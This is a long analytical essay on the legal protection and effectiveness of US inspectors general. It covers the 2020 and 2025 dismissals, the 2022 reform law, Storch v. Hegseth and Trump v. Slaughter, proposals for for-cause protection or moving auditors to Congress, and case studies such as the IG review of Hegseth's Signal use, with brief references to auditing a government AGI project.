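Both of Linick's inquiries continued after his removal. He had told the committees that an acting IG could decide whether an investigation continued and whether the office published it, which gave Akard, the acting IG, a good deal of formal power. But Akard stepped aside from the arms inquiry and left the government in early August 2020. The office published its report days later, finding that Pompeo had followed the law in declaring an emergency but that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the weapons.

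The inquiry into the Pompeos' use of resources took longer. In April 2021, three months after Pompeo's term ended, the office reported that the couple had asked employees to do personal tasks more than 100 times, contrary to ethics rules. It is hard to tell how much Linick's removal delayed the inquiry, because the pandemic had also slowed the office down.

After Fine became ineligible to chair the pandemic committee, Horowitz led it himself. House Democrats introduced a bill on April 8 that would have let Fine return as chair, but he resigned from the government.

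At the Defense Department, the war reports that Trump had tried to stop continued without interruption after Fine left, through the end of Biden's term. The law requires a lead IG to report every quarter on overseas military operations that last more than 60 days, so whoever held the post had to keep producing them. Linick's successors had no similar obligation to finish his inquiries, which depended on career staff who wanted to complete them and an acting IG who did not prevent it.

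## What did Congress change in 2022, and did it hold from 2025?

In December 2022 Congress responded to the removals of 2020 with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act. The Act set rules for the removal procedure and the choice of a temporary successor, but it left the President free to remove an IG for any reason. In June 2021 the House had voted 221 to 182 for a bill with for-cause protection, which would have let a President remove an IG only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs took this protection out that November, according to its report *Inspector General Independence and Empowerment Act* (2022).

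### New rules for old techniques

Each of the main rules answers something Trump did in 2020.

| What Trump did in 2020 | Rule since December 2022 | What a President may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gave lost confidence as the whole reason for a removal | The President must send Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days before the removal | Remove the IG for any reason, after explaining it |
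| Put the IG on paid leave immediately | No leave during those 30 days, and 15 days' notice to Congress before leave at any other time | Impose leave at once after finding that the IG poses a threat |
| Gave the office to an official of the department under audit | The IG's "first assistant" takes over | Choose a senior official from any IG's office, or a serving IG |
| Replaced acting IGs without notice or reasons | The President must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | Replace an acting IG with another qualified person |

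The old law required only "reasons" for removing an IG, and a federal appeals court had accepted Obama's statement that he had lost confidence in Gerald Walpin. A note in *5 U.S.C. Chapter 4* shows the stricter wording Congress replaced it with. A President now has to say something specific about the IG that Congress can check. But the Act does not define a good reason, so a President could still lawfully remove an IG for investigating a favorite program by explaining that objection in detail.

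The rule on leave, which the law calls "nonduty status", has a larger gap. A President can put an IG on leave immediately after finding that the IG might endanger people, destroy evidence, threaten government property or "otherwise jeopardize legitimate government interests". The last ground could cover many situations, especially if the IG has access to classified files and has just learned of their own removal. The President must still explain the finding to Congress, and anyone who fills in during the leave must come from that IG's own office.

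The vacancy rule would have kept out Stephen Akard and Howard Elliott, who in 2020 took over IG offices while working for the departments those offices audited. It would still have allowed Sean O'Donnell, who replaced Glenn Fine at Defense, because he was already an IG. Anyone the President picks who is not already an IG must hold at least a GS-15 post in an IG's office and have worked there for more than 90 days before the vacancy. An administration could place a sympathetic official in such an office, wait three months, and then create the vacancy.

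Congress also required an acting IG who takes over after a removal or during leave to report to it within 15 days on the office's ongoing work. Because this duty falls on the acting IG, it doesn't depend on the President's cooperation. If the President hasn't nominated anyone within 210 days of a vacancy, he must explain why and give a target date for a nomination. The Congressional Research Service points out that the heads of the DIA and NGA, who appoint their own IGs, must follow the same notice rule as the President.

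The new rules worked tolerably well under President Biden, who was the first to use them and accepted them. In March 2024 he notified Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, and gave more detail about a misconduct investigation of Dickman than earlier Presidents had given in such cases. Senator Chuck Grassley still found the explanation inadequate. In May Biden gave notice that he would replace the acting Commerce IG with a senior official from the Interior Department's IG office, a type of replacement the law allows.

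### The emails of January 24, 2025

Late on Friday, January 24, 2025, four days after Trump returned to office, White House personnel officials sent two-sentence emails telling about 17 IGs that "due to changing priorities" their positions were "terminated, effective immediately" (quoted in House Oversight Democrats, 2025). Their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, networks and devices. Trump had not given Congress notice or reasons.

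Robert Storch, the DoD IG, was one of those dismissed. Lawfare reported that Justice and Homeland Security were the only cabinet departments to keep their IGs, so the Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, lost its IG too.

Hannibal "Mike" Ware, the chair of CIGIE, had received one of the emails. He replied the same day that the council did not consider the emails legally sufficient to dismiss a Senate-confirmed IG. Grassley, a Republican, said there might be good reasons for the dismissals but Congress needed to know them, PBS reported in *Trump fires more than a dozen independent inspectors general at government agencies*. The White House called the IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

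The dismissals were probably not retaliation for inquiries into the new administration, which was less than a week old. Some of the dismissed IGs had crossed Trump in his first term, including Christi Grimm, whose hospital survey he had attacked in 2020, but he dismissed many others at the same time. He also does not seem to have been trying to remove bad IGs. In 2024 a panel of IGs found that the Homeland Security IG had abused his authority and engaged in substantial misconduct, but Trump kept him, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* points out.

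The evidence that a firing was retaliation is stronger at the US Agency for International Development. Trump fired the agency's IG about two weeks after the mass dismissal, just after the IG's office warned that the administration's actions had left oversight of humanitarian aid "largely non-operational".

The number of dismissed IGs has barely changed since those first weeks. AP's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* counted 17 dismissals, Lawfare counted 18 agencies, and a May 2025 report by Senator Gary Peters counted 19 IGs. In June 2026, Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, counted nearly 20. These figures leave out some acting IGs whom Trump replaced later.

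### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the dismissed IGs, led by Storch, sued on February 12, 2025. The others came from the Small Business Administration and six departments: State, Labor, Education, Agriculture, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. They argued that Trump had broken the law by not notifying Congress and by not giving specific reasons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, recognize them as the lawful IGs, stop the government from obstructing them, and award back pay.

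Two days after suing, the fired inspectors general filed an emergency motion for immediate reinstatement. Judge Ana Reyes rejected it in a hearing of about ten minutes and threatened sanctions if they did not withdraw it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*.

The government replied that the law did not require the President to wait 30 days after notifying Congress, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*. Even if that was correct, Trump had given Congress neither notice nor reasons, so the government also needed its broader argument that Congress could not limit the President's constitutional power to dismiss executive officers in this way.

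Soskin (2025), a former Transportation Department IG, supported the government. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, he argued that under the Constitution removal at will is the "overwhelming default rule" and that the few exceptions did not apply. The State of Florida (2025) and 19 other states also supported the government, while 29 Senate Democrats supported the IGs.

Reyes decided the main question on September 24, 2025. She found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act but refused to reinstate any of the IGs. She wrote that they "deserved better from their government" and listed their awards and years of service to put their contributions on record.

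Reyes did not decide whether the Act's requirements were constitutional or whether the IGs should get back pay. She paused the lawsuit until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case it was about to hear on the President's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. She said the precedents that limit removals were on "thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*.

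The lawsuit resumed after the Supreme Court's ruling in 2026. The two sides reported to Reyes on July 13. A week later she told them to prepare for summary judgment, a decision on the law without a trial, with a preliminary conference in the week of August 24. A year and a half after the emails, the eight IGs had a finding that Trump broke the law but no court-ordered remedy.

### Why did breaking the law cost so little?

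A court will normally order the government to reinstate someone only if the person would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later compensate for. Reyes assumed for the sake of argument that the notice rule, which Trump had ignored, was constitutional. But the rule entitled the IGs to at most another 30 days in office, and she did not consider being unable to work for 30 days irreparable harm. If she reinstated them, Trump could also send Congress a proper notice and lawfully remove them a month later.

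The fired IGs needed the judge to treat the violation as an attack on the structure of their office. She called it "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025).

Her reasoning follows fairly naturally from how Congress wrote the law. Just Security's *Should inspectors general be moved to the legislative branch* explains that Congress wanted the IG to stay at work for 30 days while it considered the President's reasons. So most of the harm fell on Congress, which lost the explanation and a month in which it could have questioned the IGs while they still had their files. Congress did not sue, and courts rarely let individual members sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, so the IGs had to rely on their own, smaller losses.

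Still, Reyes may have undervalued the 30 days. An IG who knows they will be removed could use that time to finish a report, hand over evidence or brief a committee in secret. Before a hearing in March, Reyes asked why the public would benefit from reinstating IGs who might spend the whole month on leave. Congress had written the 2022 limits on leave to prevent that. Trump might have avoided those limits by finding that the IGs were a threat, but he would have had to defend that finding to Congress.

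If a court holds that the emails had no legal effect, the IGs could still argue that the government owes them pay for much longer than 30 days. But back pay would not help the audits they left behind, and the prospect of owing it seems unlikely to stop a President who is determined to remove an IG.

Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, did better than the IGs under a different kind of rule, one that protects the employee directly. By law, the government may remove career prosecutors like her only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", and only after giving them notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Maurene Comey v. United States Department of Justice et al*). In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman held that the government had fired her unlawfully and granted her back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*. Her case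 is only a rough guide for IGs, because the President appoints them and the Senate confirms them.

### The vacancy rules fared better

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, found in *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* (Executive Functions, 2026) that the administration had mostly followed the 2022 rules for filling vacant IG posts, "at least nominally". As far as he could tell, whenever Trump passed over a first assistant, Trump chose someone who met the new criteria and wrote to Congress to explain. In the letters, Trump says that he is writing out of comity and that they "should not be interpreted as a concession" that Congress can limit his removal power. Most of the Senate-confirmed IG posts are vacant, but Goldsmith concludes that Trump's allies do not run most of the offices.

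It is a little puzzling that an administration would ignore the notice rule but follow the vacancy rules. One possible reason is that companies and individuals under investigation have an incentive to challenge the acts of an official who holds a post unlawfully, so breaking the vacancy rules could lead to years of legal challenges. Another is that the vacancy rules leave the President enough room to get much of what he wants.

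By September 2025, Trump had replaced three acting IGs with other people from IG offices. One of the three, René Rocque at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials were stonewalling her office's investigation of staff cuts. Trump also put a co-author of Project 2025, a conservative plan for his second term, in charge of the IG's office that would handle any internal investigation of repairs to the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool, according to *Trump fired the watchdogs. Their replacements have a different mission*, an article republished by Rep. Huffman's office.

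### The inspectors general the Senate confirmed

The vacancy rules do not apply to someone the Senate has confirmed. By the time Goldsmith wrote, the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's second-term nominees for inspector general, at Defense, the CIA, the Intelligence Community, Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Health and Human Services, Labor and the Small Business Administration. Goldsmith judged them "unusually political" as a group, said most had ties to the administration, and blamed the Senate for approving them.

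*From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reported that Cheryl Mason advised the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before becoming that department's IG. In 2026 she was also elected head of CIGIE, the post Ware held when he was dismissed. The position gives her some influence over other IGs' offices.

T. March Bell, the new IG at Health and Human Services, has described the role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump". This view is coherent, since an IG who finds fraud helps an administration that wants to cut spending, but it works less well when the IG needs to investigate one of those initiatives.

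The Senate confirmed Platte Moring, a political appointee from Trump's first term, as the Defense Department's inspector general in a single vote on a group of nominees. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, who had promised to overhaul what he called a "weaponized" IG process, found him acceptable. Goldsmith contrasts Moring with Steven Stebbins, the career official who ran the office before him and completed the critical review of Hegseth's use of Signal. Goldsmith also criticizes Moring for wanting to consult the department's leaders before approving a sensitive evaluation.

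Moring's supporters could reply that the law calls for choosing IGs without regard to party, so service under Trump should not disqualify him any more than service under Biden would disqualify someone else. A Secretary may also share secrets more readily with an IG he trusts. But the Secretary of Defense has so much control over the IG's most sensitive work that the Defense Department's IG needs to be unusually willing to disagree with him.

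Critics of Christopher Fox, the Intelligence Community Inspector General, can point out that he previously advised Tulsi Gabbard and that the complaint about her was slow to reach Congress. In his defense, the delay began months before he took office, and he did send Congress the complaint even though he had recently worked for her as an adviser.

Less evidence is available about the CIA's IG, Peter Thomson, whom the Senate had approved by September 2025. Government Executive reported Democratic criticism of Mason at the time but none of Thomson. Goldsmith includes the CIA post in his eight and says that most of the eight have ties to the administration, but he does not discuss Thomson's background. Because the CIA IG's reports are largely classified, outsiders may have no good way to judge Thomson for years.

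A nominee's background is an imperfect guide to how independently they will act as IG. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman who became the Labor Department's IG, completed an investigation damaging to Trump's own Labor Secretary. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had dismissed as the Interior Department's IG, welcomed the result in *Statement on Labor Department IG Report* (2026) but also condemned D'Esposito's partisan activity while in office.

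Watchdog groups have complained that Trump leaves too many IG posts without a Senate-confirmed IG. Goldsmith reluctantly prefers the vacancies, because he expects career officials to work more independently than Trump's nominees would. He may be right, but Trump can replace an acting IG with someone else from an IG's office by giving Congress 30 days' notice, and Rocque's case suggests that an acting IG who complains to Congress may not keep the job for long. Trump nominees confirmed by the Senate now hold the IG posts at Defense, the CIA and the ODNI.

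## Could Congress make an inspector general harder to remove?

After the law failed to prevent the dismissal of IGs in January 2025, Congress could try to strengthen it by adding the for-cause protection that a Senate committee rejected in 2021. Such protections usually allow removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". To dismiss the IGs lawfully under that rule, Trump would have needed evidence that each one had done the job badly. Giving Congress notice and waiting a month would not have been enough.

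The dispute over Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook suggests how much difference this could make. President Trump tried to fire her in August 2025, alleging that she had made false statements on mortgage agreements. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to keep her in office while her lawsuit continued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Court held that "cause" meant unfitness for the post, and that wanting a more congenial governor was not enough. It also held that the President had to explain the evidence to her and give her a chance to respond.

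But the Court accepted Cook's protection because of a long American tradition of keeping central banking away from politics. On the same day, it ruled that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business competition. No court has decided whether these rulings allow Congress to protect an IG.

### Who may fire an executive official?

Under the Constitution, the President appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent, and they answer only to the President. Inferior officers have a supervisor below the President, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint them. The Constitution mentions no way to remove officers except impeachment. But it gives "the executive Power" to the President, and James Madison argued in the First Congress in 1789 that this included the power to remove officials. Congress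 then worded the laws creating the first departments as if the President already had that power.

The Supreme Court adopted Madison's view in *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 law required the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster. President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate. Myers sued for back pay and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, reasoned that a President cannot execute the laws alone, so he must be able to remove subordinates for whom he can no longer be responsible.

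Nine years later a unanimous Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled for the executor, reasoning that the FTC exercised no executive power. It said the FTC was helping the courts when it recommended remedies in antitrust cases, and helping Congress when it investigated and reported. This understated the FTC's executive role, since the agency also brought charges against companies, but Congress relied on the ruling to create dozens of independent agencies.

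*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned an official more like an IG. Congress had created independent counsels to investigate and prosecute senior officials. Judges appointed them, and the Attorney General could remove them only for good cause. The Court upheld this arrangement 7 to 1. It accepted that prosecution was executive work and asked whether the restriction kept the President from doing his constitutional duty. It decided that the restriction did not, because the counsel was an inferior officer with a narrow task and no say over policy, whose office closed when the task was done.

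From 2010 the Court became much less willing to allow such limits. That year it struck down an arrangement in which officials protected from at-will removal could be removed only by other officials with the same protection. In *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By then it recognized only two exceptions to the President's removal power, one for expert commissions and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

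### What *Slaughter* decided and left open

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one person so that voters know whom to blame, and that the President must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises that power for him. Roberts considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies all executive.

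Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution does not mention a removal power, and that Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had relied on *Humphrey's* for 90 years in structuring the government. She also complained that the majority would not explain the limits of its theory.

This matters for IGs because the majority decided less than its reasoning might support. Roberts declined to define executive power or to settle the position of officials not before the Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that he did not explicitly address inferior officers. *United States v. Perkins* (1886), a case about a naval cadet engineer, still covers some of them. The Court held there that when Congress lets department heads appoint inferior officers, it may also restrict their removal.

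Lawyers disagree about how long *Perkins* will remain good law. Lawfare argued for reading *Slaughter* narrowly because the majority did not cite the precedents on inferior officers, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined it, described the holding as being about "principal officers". But at oral argument, the government did not deny that its reasoning extended to inferior officers. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

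The first court to consider the question after *Slaughter* sided with the official, Mary Comans, who had lost her job as chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency in February 2025. In July 2026 Judge Michael Nachmanoff held that *Perkins* was still good law and that Congress could limit the removal of inferior officers. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), who explain the ruling in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, agree with it but expect the issue to reach the Supreme Court soon. One trial judge's ruling gives Congress little to rely on. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and whose members the President can now remove at will, has taken the government's side on inferior officers.

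### Does an inspector general exercise executive power?

The best argument for protecting IGs, which Garvey made for the Congressional Research Service in 2021, doesn't depend on *Humphrey's*. He thought *Morrison* and *Seila Law* were the relevant cases because an IG works alone rather than on a commission, and he concluded that Congress could probably give most IGs for-cause protection. *Slaughter* overruled neither case, so his argument survives, though the Court would now be less sympathetic to it.

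An IG can investigate and recommend but cannot make rules, prosecute anyone or order an agency to change. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission, the Court treated investigating and gathering information as work that Congress could give to one of its own committees. Roberts cited that passage in *Slaughter* to show that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He added that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. At least half of what IGs do is help Congress in this way.

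However, IGs also serve the agency head, and many help enforce criminal law. The Attorney General can authorize IGs and their investigators to carry firearms, make arrests and execute search warrants. By Garvey's figures, IG investigations led to 4,749 indictments or similar charges in fiscal year 2017. IGs can also subpoena private companies. A few pages before he cited *Buckley*, Roberts endorsed a description of both investigative and prosecutorial powers as "quintessentially executive".

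Both sides can therefore quote *Slaughter*. The IGs' lawyers could answer that Roberts was discussing an agency that investigates private businesses, whereas an IG mostly examines the government. *Seila Law* drew a similar distinction, describing the independent counsel's powers as "trained inward". This argument is stronger for an audit of how an agency tests an AI model than for a subpoena to the company that trained the model.

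Congress could improve an IG's chances of keeping protection from removal by taking away the powers to arrest and search, which an auditor of an AGI project might rarely need. By the same reasoning, an auditor whom Congress allowed to halt a model's training would be exercising executive power and would be easier for a President to remove.

### Presidential appointment and supervision

The Federalist's *The Constitution Vindicates Trump's Firing of 17 Inspectors General* (2025) argued that IGs cannot be inferior officers because the President appoints them, and so *Morrison* cannot justify protecting them from removal. This argument is not very persuasive, since Congress may also require presidential appointment and Senate consent for inferior officers. To decide whether an officer is inferior, the Supreme Court has more often asked whether someone below the President supervises the officer's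 work, and it has called the agency head an IG's supervising authority.

The powers that most weaken defense and intelligence IGs also strengthen the legal case for protecting them from removal. If the Secretary of Defense can direct the DoD IG's sensitive work or prohibit an audit, the Secretary is plainly the IG's superior. Congress might want to abolish the prohibition power and add for-cause protection in the same law, but each change would make the other harder to defend in court.

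A better objection is that an IG's job probably exceeds the limits in *Morrison*. Goldsmith made this argument in Lawfare (2025), though he accepted that an IG is probably an inferior officer. Unlike the independent counsel in that case, an IG cannot prosecute, but the job has a broad jurisdiction, no end date and the freedom to open any inquiry. Spitzer (2022), whose research Goldsmith relied on, concluded that for-cause protection for IGs would be invalid. Garvey answers that the Court has never clearly required a protected officer to serve a fixed term. Congress could also partly meet the objection by creating a temporary IG for a single program.

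The method of appointment is a separate obstacle. *Perkins* concerned officers appointed by department heads, but the President appoints six of the eight IGs who matter most for defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons. Frank Myers was only a local postmaster, but the President had appointed him with the Senate's consent, and the Court upheld his removal. To bring the DoD IG under *Perkins*, Congress could have the Secretary of Defense appoint the IG and forbid removal without cause. The IG would then be harder to fire but would owe the job to the official under audit. Congress could instead let judges choose the IG, as they did independent counsels, though judges know little about auditing secret programs.

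The Postal Service provides one working example outside national security. Its governors appoint the IG to a seven-year term and can remove the IG only for cause. In 2021 Garvey found no other IG with such protection.

Secret programs would probably make removal protection even harder to defend. Even the dissenters in *Slaughter* accepted that courts could block a law that prevented a President from carrying out his own functions in war or foreign affairs. The government would surely argue that an IG with access to military plans or covert operations affects those functions. Defenders of the protection would have a good reply, that an auditor who can only write reports does not prevent the President from doing anything. But the present Court would more likely than not reject for-cause protection for an IG whom the President appoints. An IG whom a department head appoints would have a better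 chance while *Perkins* stands.

### Why a notice rule is safer

A rule that makes the President explain a removal is easier to defend than one that limits his reasons, because he can still remove an official for any reason. *Seila Law* gives this some support. According to Garvey, the Court suggested there that the President could remove the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, for any reason, even though he had to give Congress his reasons. The law in *Myers* was much more intrusive because it gave the Senate a veto over removals.

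The 30-day wait in the present rule is at more risk. In *Slaughter*, Roberts relied on the principle that a power the Constitution gives the President cannot be "modified, abridged, or diminished" by Congress. A President's lawyers could argue that making him keep an official for a month violates that principle. The burden is small, but the majority's principle has no obvious exception for small burdens. The judge in *Storch v. Hegseth* may have to decide the question.

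Congress could also require an explanation on the day of any removal, in a separate provision that would survive if a court struck down the waiting period before removal. The original Inspector General Act of 1978 required an explanation but no advance notice, which Congress added in 2008. An explanation given after the IG had left would be less useful than one given beforehand.

While drafting the 1978 Act, the House dropped a requirement that the President give reasons for removing an IG, because the Justice Department objected to it. The House instead required the Comptroller General, the head of the GAO, to investigate the circumstances of every removal and report to Congress. The Senate restored the President's duty, and the House accepted the Senate's version. The House's idea is worth reconsidering because it requires nothing of the President and so is very hard to attack under *Slaughter*.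 It would also have given Congress an account of the 2025 dismissals that did not depend on the White House's cooperation or on eight IGs suing.

These rules work only if removing an inspector general has consequences for the President. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that Congress can give officials some independence without for-cause protection, so long as its members will "bear the political heat". For instance, the Senate could refuse to confirm a replacement until it received a proper explanation for the removal. After the 2025 dismissals, it instead confirmed several of Trump's nominees.

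### Moving the auditor to Congress

A proposal in Just Security would move the IGs' offices into the legislative branch, perhaps with the GAO coordinating them. The President could not then fire the IGs, because they would work for Congress. *Slaughter* is, if anything, encouraging for this proposal, because Roberts objected only to Congress imposing its independent agencies on the President.

Congress has already made one federal auditor, the Comptroller General, hard to remove. Until 1921, Treasury officials audited federal spending, so the executive branch was auditing itself. The Budget and Accounting Act moved that work to the GAO, which the Comptroller General heads. President Wilson had vetoed an earlier version because he believed he should be able to fire the Comptroller General, but his successor, Warren Harding, signed the Act. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term,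 long enough to outlast any President. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, and the President makes the appointment. Apart from impeachment, only a joint resolution of Congress, passed for cause and after a hearing, can end the term early.

The GAO has kept this independence, and no IG has had comparable security. President Herbert Hoover tried to dismantle the GAO by executive order in 1932, and others tried to abolish or weaken it later that decade, but it survived.

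Moving IGs to Congress would limit their powers, because an official whom Congress can remove may not hold executive power. The Supreme Court established this in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), when it struck down a law that let the Comptroller General determine budget cuts that the President then had to make. IGs would probably have to give up search warrants, arrests and their part in criminal investigations. They might keep the power to subpoena companies, since Congress has that power too. For the same reason, Congress could not let an auditor in its own branch order an AGI project to stop.

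Losing direct access to records would probably hurt an auditor more. Just Security notes that IGs can open files on their agencies' cloud systems without requesting them, and can talk to the agency head. An auditor from another branch has to request files, which gives the agency time to decide what to hand over. The Justice Department would probably encourage delay, since it argued in 1977 that continuous oversight of executive agencies was not a proper job for Congress.

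The GAO has had particular difficulty auditing intelligence agencies. It told Congress in 2001 that it had stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency gave it too little access. The Comptroller General can sue most agencies for records, but not for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 1988 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the law on intelligence oversight kept the GAO from reviewing intelligence activities, but the GAO disputed that reading.

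In 2010, Congress tried to improve the GAO's access to information by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for it. Under the resulting 2011 directive, agencies had to cooperate and could not refuse information only because it was classified. But they were generally not to give the GAO information for reviews of core intelligence work, including collection, analysis and counterintelligence.

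The GAO does much better elsewhere. It reports every year on the Defense Department's largest weapons programs and has long audited the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. Its value as a substitute for an IG would depend heavily on where the government put an AGI project. In the Energy Department's laboratories, the GAO would have decades of experience and an ordinary right to sue for records. At the NSA, the President could block such a lawsuit without firing anyone, by designating the project as foreign intelligence.

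## How much do inspectors general achieve when leaders resist them?

Protecting an auditor from removal matters little if audits change nothing. IGs publish figures about their own results that make them look like an excellent investment. The Defense Department IG's office reported that it returned $8 to the government for every $1 it spent in the year to September 2025 (DoD OIG, 2026). In the second half of that year, it issued 93 reports and advisories containing 353 recommendations. It also identified $3.7 billion in "potential monetary benefits" and helped recover more than $1.22 billion through criminal investigations.

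The recoveries are fairly solid evidence, but the potential benefits depend on managers acting on the advice. Both figures are also weighted toward work on contracts and bills, where savings are easy to count. An IG who caught an agency spying unlawfully, or about to use a weapon that didn't work, might add nothing to either total.

The share of recommendations adopted and the number of reports issued are also flawed measures of what an IG achieves. An IG can raise the adoption rate by recommending only what managers will accept, and a count of reports gives a review of one office the same weight as a review of a whole program. Neither figure is much help in understanding what happens when an agency's leaders do not want the work done, and case studies are more useful for that.

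### Five reviews after September 11

In *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), the legal scholar Shirin Sinnar compared five IG reviews of counterterrorism practices and found that they varied greatly in independence and rigor. Two of the reviews came from the Justice Department's IG and one each from the IGs at Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. They covered the detention of hundreds of immigrants after the September 11 attacks, the FBI's collection of phone and email records, the transfer of the Canadian citizen Maher Arar to Syria, the military's monitoring of domestic protests, and the CIA's interrogations.

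The better reviews uncovered a great deal. *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (Sinnar 2012), a shorter account of the same research, describes how the FBI had persuaded phone companies hundreds of times to hand over customers' records. Its "exigent letters" to the companies falsely claimed that there was an emergency and that the FBI had already requested grand jury subpoenas. The practice was secret, so nobody could have sued to stop it. The FBI used the letters far less once it was known that the Justice Department's IG was investigating, and it banned them after he exposed them in 2007.

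An IG can also criticize conduct that may be legal. In a 2003 review, the Justice Department's IG criticized the immigrant detentions for the harm they did to innocent people, even though the department's lawyers had approved them and the courts had not yet ruled. The review drew wide attention in Congress and the press, and helped some former detainees win a settlement.

The results were much weaker on remedies. Even the strongest reviews led to no real consequences for senior officials and did little to limit agencies' discretion. After banning exigent letters, the FBI claimed a new legal basis for asking phone companies for records, and by 2012 Congress had not acted on the IG's request to control its use. The IGs also avoided ruling on constitutional rights. Sinnar suspected that they sometimes did not propose the strongest reforms because they wanted to preserve working relationships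 with their agencies.

She did not conclude that IGs should have power to enforce their recommendations. In her view, agencies give IGs more freedom to criticize because the criticism is not binding. This seems plausible, though it means that IGs' lack of enforcement power may partly explain both their freedom and their lack of effect.

Five well-known reviews cannot show how often IGs get results, because they leave out reviews that were never started. The record on remedies may also look worse in these cases than it would elsewhere, because the people harmed were mostly immigrants, foreigners and Muslims, whom few politicians wanted to defend. Congress might respond more readily to a danger to its members' own voters, such as an unsafe AI model.

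An IG can also fail without anyone obstructing the office. In *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), a later comparison of watchdogs inside national security agencies, Sinnar warned that they always risk drifting from protecting rights toward protecting national security.

### Hegseth's Signal messages

Sinnar also worried that acting IGs might lack the authority and the incentive to do tough reviews. Steven Stebbins, the acting DoD IG in 2025, is a good counterexample. On March 26 of that year, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked him to look into Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal. Eight days later, Stebbins told Hegseth in a DoD OIG memo (2025) that he was opening an evaluation.

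In December, DoD OIG (2025) reported that Hegseth had used his personal phone on March 15 to send details of coming air strikes in Yemen to a group chat with 19 members, including a journalist. The details, sent roughly two to four hours before the strikes, included the number of manned US aircraft and the times they would strike. Some of the details matched an email that US Central Command, which ran the operation, had classified as secret.

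Hegseth declined an interview, but wrote that he had the authority to declassify the information and had decided it was safe to share. Stebbins accepted that Hegseth had this authority, so he did not find that Hegseth had sent classified material. But he found that Hegseth had broken the department's rules on personal phones and unapproved apps, and had created a risk to US forces. The department had also failed to keep the messages as the law required. Some were deleted automatically, so Stebbins had to rely partly on the transcript published by *The Atlantic*.

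A department lawyer sent Stebbins "additional context" without supporting documents. Stebbins left it out of his findings and printed it at the back with management's other comments. This was a sensible response to pressure from the people under review, because readers could see the request and his reason for refusing it.

The report made only one recommendation, that Central Command check how it marks classified paragraphs. The command had already done this before the report came out, so the adoption rate was 100%. A companion DoD OIG report (2025) recommended better training for senior officials. Neither recommendation could do much about a Secretary whom only the President can discipline. Hegseth's spokesman called the findings a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One (2025) pointed out that the report did not support that claim. As in Sinnar's cases, the public got a reliable account and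 the senior official kept his job.

### Boat strikes and a war

Stebbins's Senate-confirmed successor, Platte Moring, at first seemed less willing to examine sensitive matters. In the fall of 2025, the US military had begun attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it suspected of carrying drugs. Moring's staff proposed to evaluate how the military chose its targets. In spring 2026, Executive Functions recounted New York Times reporting that Moring froze the proposal because he wanted to consult the department's leaders and worried that the review "could become highly political".

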